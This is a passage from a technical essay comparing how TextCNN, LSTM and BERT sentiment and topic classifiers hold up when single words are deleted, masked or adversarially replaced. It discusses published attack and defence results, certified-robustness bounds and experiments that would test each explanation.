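Self-attention doesn't guarantee a small effect either. An attention head outputs a weighted average $z = \sum_j a_j v_j$ of the value vectors. In the first layer, deleting a word with weight $a$ and value $v$ leaves the other words' match strengths as they were (ignoring the shift in position), and their weights grow by a factor of $1/(1-a)$. The output changes by

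$$\frac{z - a v}{1-a} - z = \frac{a}{1-a}\,(z - v)$$

If all $n$ words have equal weight, $a = 1/n$ and the formula reduces to the one for averages. The factor $a/(1-a)$ is then about 0.05 for a 20-word text. A word with half the total weight has a factor of 1, and one with 95%, like the trigger in the earlier example, has a factor of 19. Depending on its training, a head can behave like fastText's average or almost like TextCNN's maximum.

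Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, compared self-attention with recurrent networks in practice, and their experiment included a transformer without pretraining. They attacked three sentiment classifiers for Yelp reviews: a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer on top, BERT, and a three-layer version of BERT trained only on the reviews. Each attack replaced one word, and they used 100 reviews that all three models classified correctly. The attacks succeeded at these rates (in per cent):

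| | LSTM | BERT | Transformer without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any attack | 90.7 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Random word, random replacement | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Replacement by a synonym | 27 | 6 | 15 |
| Word with the most attention, any replacement | 62 | 17 | 35 |
| Most influential word, any replacement | 79 | 52 | 53 |

Against the strongest attack, the transformer without pretraining did as well as BERT and far better than the LSTM, although it was the least accurate of the three. Neither pretraining nor accuracy can therefore explain the 26-point gap with the LSTM, which is about four times the standard error for 100 reviews. Pretraining may still have helped against synonyms, where BERT did better than the smaller transformer.

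The strongest attack first finds the word that matters most by replacing each word in turn with a vector of zeros. This step is a deletion test, but Hsieh and colleagues report only the results after replacing that word with another. Their success rates are therefore at best a loose upper limit on how often a prediction rested on one word.

They also overstate the LSTM's disadvantage, because the attack may turn "good" into "bad", and a classifier should then change its label. In a variant that chose replacements close to the original sentence, the attack succeeded on 78% of the texts for the LSTM and 50% for BERT. Human judges agreed with the original label on 52.1% of the altered texts for the LSTM and 68.8% for BERT. If the judges saw the successful attacks, as seems likely, the LSTM was wrong to change its label on about 41% of the texts, and BERT on about 34%.

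Hsieh and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the transformers' resistance. Changing one word's input vector by $\Delta x$ changes only one of the match strengths at each of the other positions $i$, and it changes that one by $x_i^\top W^Q (W^K)^\top \Delta x$, where $W^Q$ and $W^K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. If the vectors $x_i$ are spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions and $\Delta x$ is no longer than $\delta$, the average change is at most

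$$\frac{C\,\delta}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad C = \lVert W^Q \rVert\, \lVert W^K \rVert$$

so in a space of many dimensions most positions hardly react. In a recurrent network, by contrast, the change passes into every later state. Their measurements fit this: the attack changed the LSTM's internal vectors by 83% of their length on average and BERT's by 56%.

The proof covers only the match strengths in a single layer, not the label. It also assumes that the vectors point in random directions, but training adjusts queries and keys so that informative words stand out. The theorem therefore describes a typical word better than "superb" or a trigger.

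Other results suggest that mixing context helps even without self-attention between words. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's deletion test, replacing the CNN with an LSTM that used the same kind of frozen static vectors closed about two thirds of the gap to BERT, though part of that may be because their word rankings are weaker in networks that mix context. *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) reports that LSTMs answering questions about texts withstood distracting added sentences much better than CNNs did.

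The cleanest test of self-attention would be to train a transformer and a CNN from scratch on the same frozen GloVe vectors, then delete single words from their inputs.

### Practice with missing words

Unlike BERT, TextCNN is not trained on masks, so its score for a masked sentence depends on the vector that the developer assigns to the mask. In "a moving, tender film", replacing "moving" with a neutral blank gives a score of 1.3, as in the deletion test. But if the mask is an unknown word with a random vector, and that vector happens to produce a response of 2.0 on the negative filter, the score is 1.6 − 2.0 = −0.4. The label flips although "tender" is still there, because the defence has in effect inserted an unfavourable word.

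A vector of zeros would avoid this, since it adds nothing to a filter's sum. Zhang and colleagues blanked words that way in Text-CRS. Other fillers can add to the sum, by amounts that vary. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, the marker for unknown words contributed between −0.06 and 0.28 to the windows that contained it, while the word "fits" contributed 2.36 to one of those windows. The padding marker contributed up to 1.65.

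Kim's dropout switches off random filters rather than words, so it does not prepare TextCNN for missing words. If 60 filters respond to "moving", dropout leaves about 30 of them on and the network can still rely on the word, whereas removing the word affects all 60.

One objection to this explanation is that BERT was trained with masks to predict words, while the developer normally fine-tunes it on texts without masks. Pretraining with masks isn't enough to make a classifier robust in general. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, attacked an ordinary RoBERTa classifier with the synonym attack TextFooler, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 15.8% on AG News and from 91.5% to 0.5% on IMDB.

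Their defence, RanMASK, includes masked texts in fine-tuning and, like Text-CRS, combines the results for many masked copies of each text. Under the same attack on AG News, accuracy was 42.7% when they averaged the copies' scores and 55.1% when they used a majority vote, but they warn that voting also interferes with this kind of attack, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. They chose models like BERT because these can partly reconstruct masked words, but did not test whether a static model would have done worse. *RobustMask* (2025) has since applied random masking to models that rank search results.

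The accuracy of RanMASK on unattacked texts shows how much a contextual model can do without, at least when it has practised and can combine 1,000 copies:

| Share of words masked | AG News (%) | SST-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 91.2 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 84.3 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 81.4 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 49.6 |

A news item contains many words that reveal its topic, and a few usually remain after masking. Training failed altogether when 90% of each SST-2 sentence was masked, which left only about two words. Zeng and colleagues explain that the sentiment of a sentence often depends on a few particular words, and no model can predict it once those words are masked.

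RanMASK also comes with a guarantee. Suppose a text has $h$ words, each copy keeps $k$ of them, and a share $p$ of the copies gets the correct label. An attacker changes $d$ words. In the worst case, every copy that contains a changed word now gets the wrong label, and the vote depends on the others. If copies with and without those words were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the correct label keeps its majority when

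$$p \cdot \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k} > \frac{1}{2}$$

For a single changed word, the fraction is the share of words masked, so a guarantee for one word requires masking more than half the text. But Zeng and colleagues report such a guarantee at masking rates as low as 20%, and their published procedure seems to count one word too many. After correction, their best results guarantee the labels of more than half the texts against any change to four words on AG News (instead of five) and one word on SST-2 (instead of two).

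Even this is too generous for predictions that rely on a single word, which are exactly the cases where the assumption behind the formula fails. Suppose 80% of the words are masked, and every copy that contains "moving" is classified correctly, as are 60% of the others. Overall, $p$ is 0.68, and the formula gives 0.68 × 0.8 = 0.54, enough for a guarantee. But only 48% of all copies are both correct and free of "moving", so an attacker who changes that word could change the outcome of the vote.

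Static classifiers can learn to cope with gaps as well. The LSTM in Text-CRS, with frozen GloVe vectors, did so after training on blanked texts. Sachan and colleagues went further and removed the influential words on purpose. Their classifier was a bidirectional LSTM that started from word2vec vectors. For each word $w$, they kept a running average $A(w)$ of how strongly training wanted to change its vector, which is large for label-specific keywords, and dropped the word from training texts with probability

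$$P(w) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{t}{A(w)}}$$

where $t$ is a small constant. A word with an average of $4t$ disappears half the time, and one with $100t$ disappears 90% of the time. In a simpler variant, they replaced keywords with a placeholder that got a new random vector at each occurrence. Accuracy on texts with unfamiliar keywords, compared with accuracy on a random division of the data, was (in per cent):

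| Dataset | Unfamiliar keywords, ordinary training | Unfamiliar keywords, word dropout | Random division, ordinary training | Random division, word dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, two labels | 83.1 | 86.0 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| IMDB, five labels | 48.9 | 52.6 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| Scientific abstracts | 46.5 | 49.1 | 67.8 | 67.2 |

With word dropout, the static model relied less on familiar keywords and scored less than one point lower on ordinary texts. The loss isn't always this small. *EUREKA* (2022), a project on recognising euphemisms, omitted word dropout from a network that averages vectors because it had lowered performance in early tests.

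The obvious way to test the 2023 claim is to run AttDef on two TextCNNs, one trained with word dropout and one without. Repeating the test with a zero vector, an unknown-word vector and plain deletion would show how much of the ten-point loss comes from the mask itself. The word vectors would stay static in both experiments.

### Accuracy and a wider range of cues

A more accurate classifier may simply have learned more signs of praise and criticism. If BERT has learned to use both "moving" and "unhurried" but TextCNN has learned only "moving", then TextCNN depends on that word in a review that contains both, while BERT can also use "unhurried". The more accurate classifier's predictions may also have wider margins, so that losing a word lowers the score without changing its sign. But a wide margin did not protect the stripped-down TextCNN when the whole margin came from one word, so the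 greater range of cues is the more promising part of this explanation.

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained classifiers on one kind of text and tested them on another. Moving from IMDB to SST-2 leaves a model with about a twelfth of the words it is used to, so it has to manage with far fewer cues. These are some of their accuracies (in per cent):

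| Model | Trained and tested on IMDB | Trained on IMDB, tested on SST-2 | Trained and tested on SST-2 | Trained on SST-2, tested on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe vectors | 83.5 | 77.5 | 80.3 | 74.5 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 89.9 | 63.7 | 87.5 | 78.0 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 91.3 | 79.9 | 87.4 | 82.1 |
| CNN, word2vec | 91.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 81.0 |
| CNN, GloVe | 91.0 | 80.0 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| BERT-base | 91.8 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 87.5 |

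When trained on IMDB, the CNNs scored within a point of BERT on IMDB but 5 to 8 points below it on SST-2. Similar accuracy on familiar texts evidently doesn't guarantee similar robustness, and Hendrycks and colleagues call the explanation that pretrained models are "simply more accurate" flawed. BERT's robustness advantage disappears when the models are trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDB, where cues are more plentiful. BERT and the word2vec CNN both lost 4.4 points, and the GloVe CNN lost 3.8.

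After training on IMDB, the same LSTM scored 16 points higher on SST-2 with GloVe than with word2vec. Both embeddings are static, yet this gap was twice as large as the one between the GloVe LSTM and BERT.

The amount of training text alone doesn't explain the difference either. GloVe was trained on roughly 840 billion tokens, far more than BERT. The variety of the text may matter more, and so may the fact that BERT's pretraining also trained the layers that combine words. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining data than BERT-large, generalized better to new kinds of text. Making a model bigger without changing its data did not reliably help.

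ULMFiT, the pretrained LSTM from the shuffling tests, has no self-attention and was not trained with masks. When Taware and colleagues made shuffled sentences an extra class, it still recognised 98% of them on SST-2, as many as BERT. Pretraining therefore seems to matter more than self-attention for word order. Hsieh and colleagues' results suggest the opposite when single words are replaced, so the cause may depend on which kind of robustness one measures.

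One could control for accuracy by training BERT on fewer examples until it makes as many mistakes as TextCNN, and then deleting words only from texts that both models classify correctly. Hsieh and colleagues limited deletions to such texts but did not reduce BERT's training data to match the models' accuracy.

### Experiments that change one part

The experiments below would test the explanations separately. Researchers have run some of them or similar ones, but none appears to have published the share of predictions that change when one word is deleted.

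| Design | What it would isolate | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|
| TextCNN with averages instead of maxima | Pooling | Averaging and maximum models on unfamiliar keywords, by Sachan and colleagues |
| Transformer on frozen GloVe vectors | Self-attention | None with single-word deletion |
| Transformer without pretraining | Pretraining | One-word replacement, by Hsieh and colleagues |
| TextCNN with word dropout | Practice with gaps | Word dropout in an LSTM, by Sachan and colleagues |
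| TextCNN's filters on frozen BERT vectors | Contextual vectors | None with single-word deletion |

The last design tests the claim about static embeddings most directly, but comparing a CNN on BERT's vectors with a CNN on GloVe would mix the effect of context with that of BERT's pretraining. A fairer baseline is BERT's own lookup table, which is static but comes from the same pretraining. The experimenter would train the same filters once on the table's vectors and once on those from BERT's top layer. The experimenter would also have to remove the word before BERT processes the text, because erasing its vector afterwards would leave traces of it in the neighbouring vectors and make the contextual model look better than it would under AttDef.

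*Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) changes the word vectors of a TextCNN but keeps them static. It adds a term to the training objective that acts only on the lookup table, pulling each word's vector towards those of its synonyms and pushing it away from those of other words. On IMDB, a synonym attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CNN from 89.7% to 0.6%. With the adjusted table, accuracy was 88.1% before the attack and 81.1% under it. For an LSTM, the adjusted table raised accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 79.0%.

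The defenders used the attacker's definition of a synonym, which makes their task easier. Bringing the vectors for "moving" and "touching" closer together also doesn't help when the word has been deleted from a review. Still, the improved CNN gives each word the same vector in every sentence, so the earlier sharp drop in accuracy under substitution came from the vectors' relative positions. A comparable result for deletion would be a TextCNN that keeps its fixed vectors, is trained with word dropout, and then loses about as little accuracy under AttDef as BERT does.
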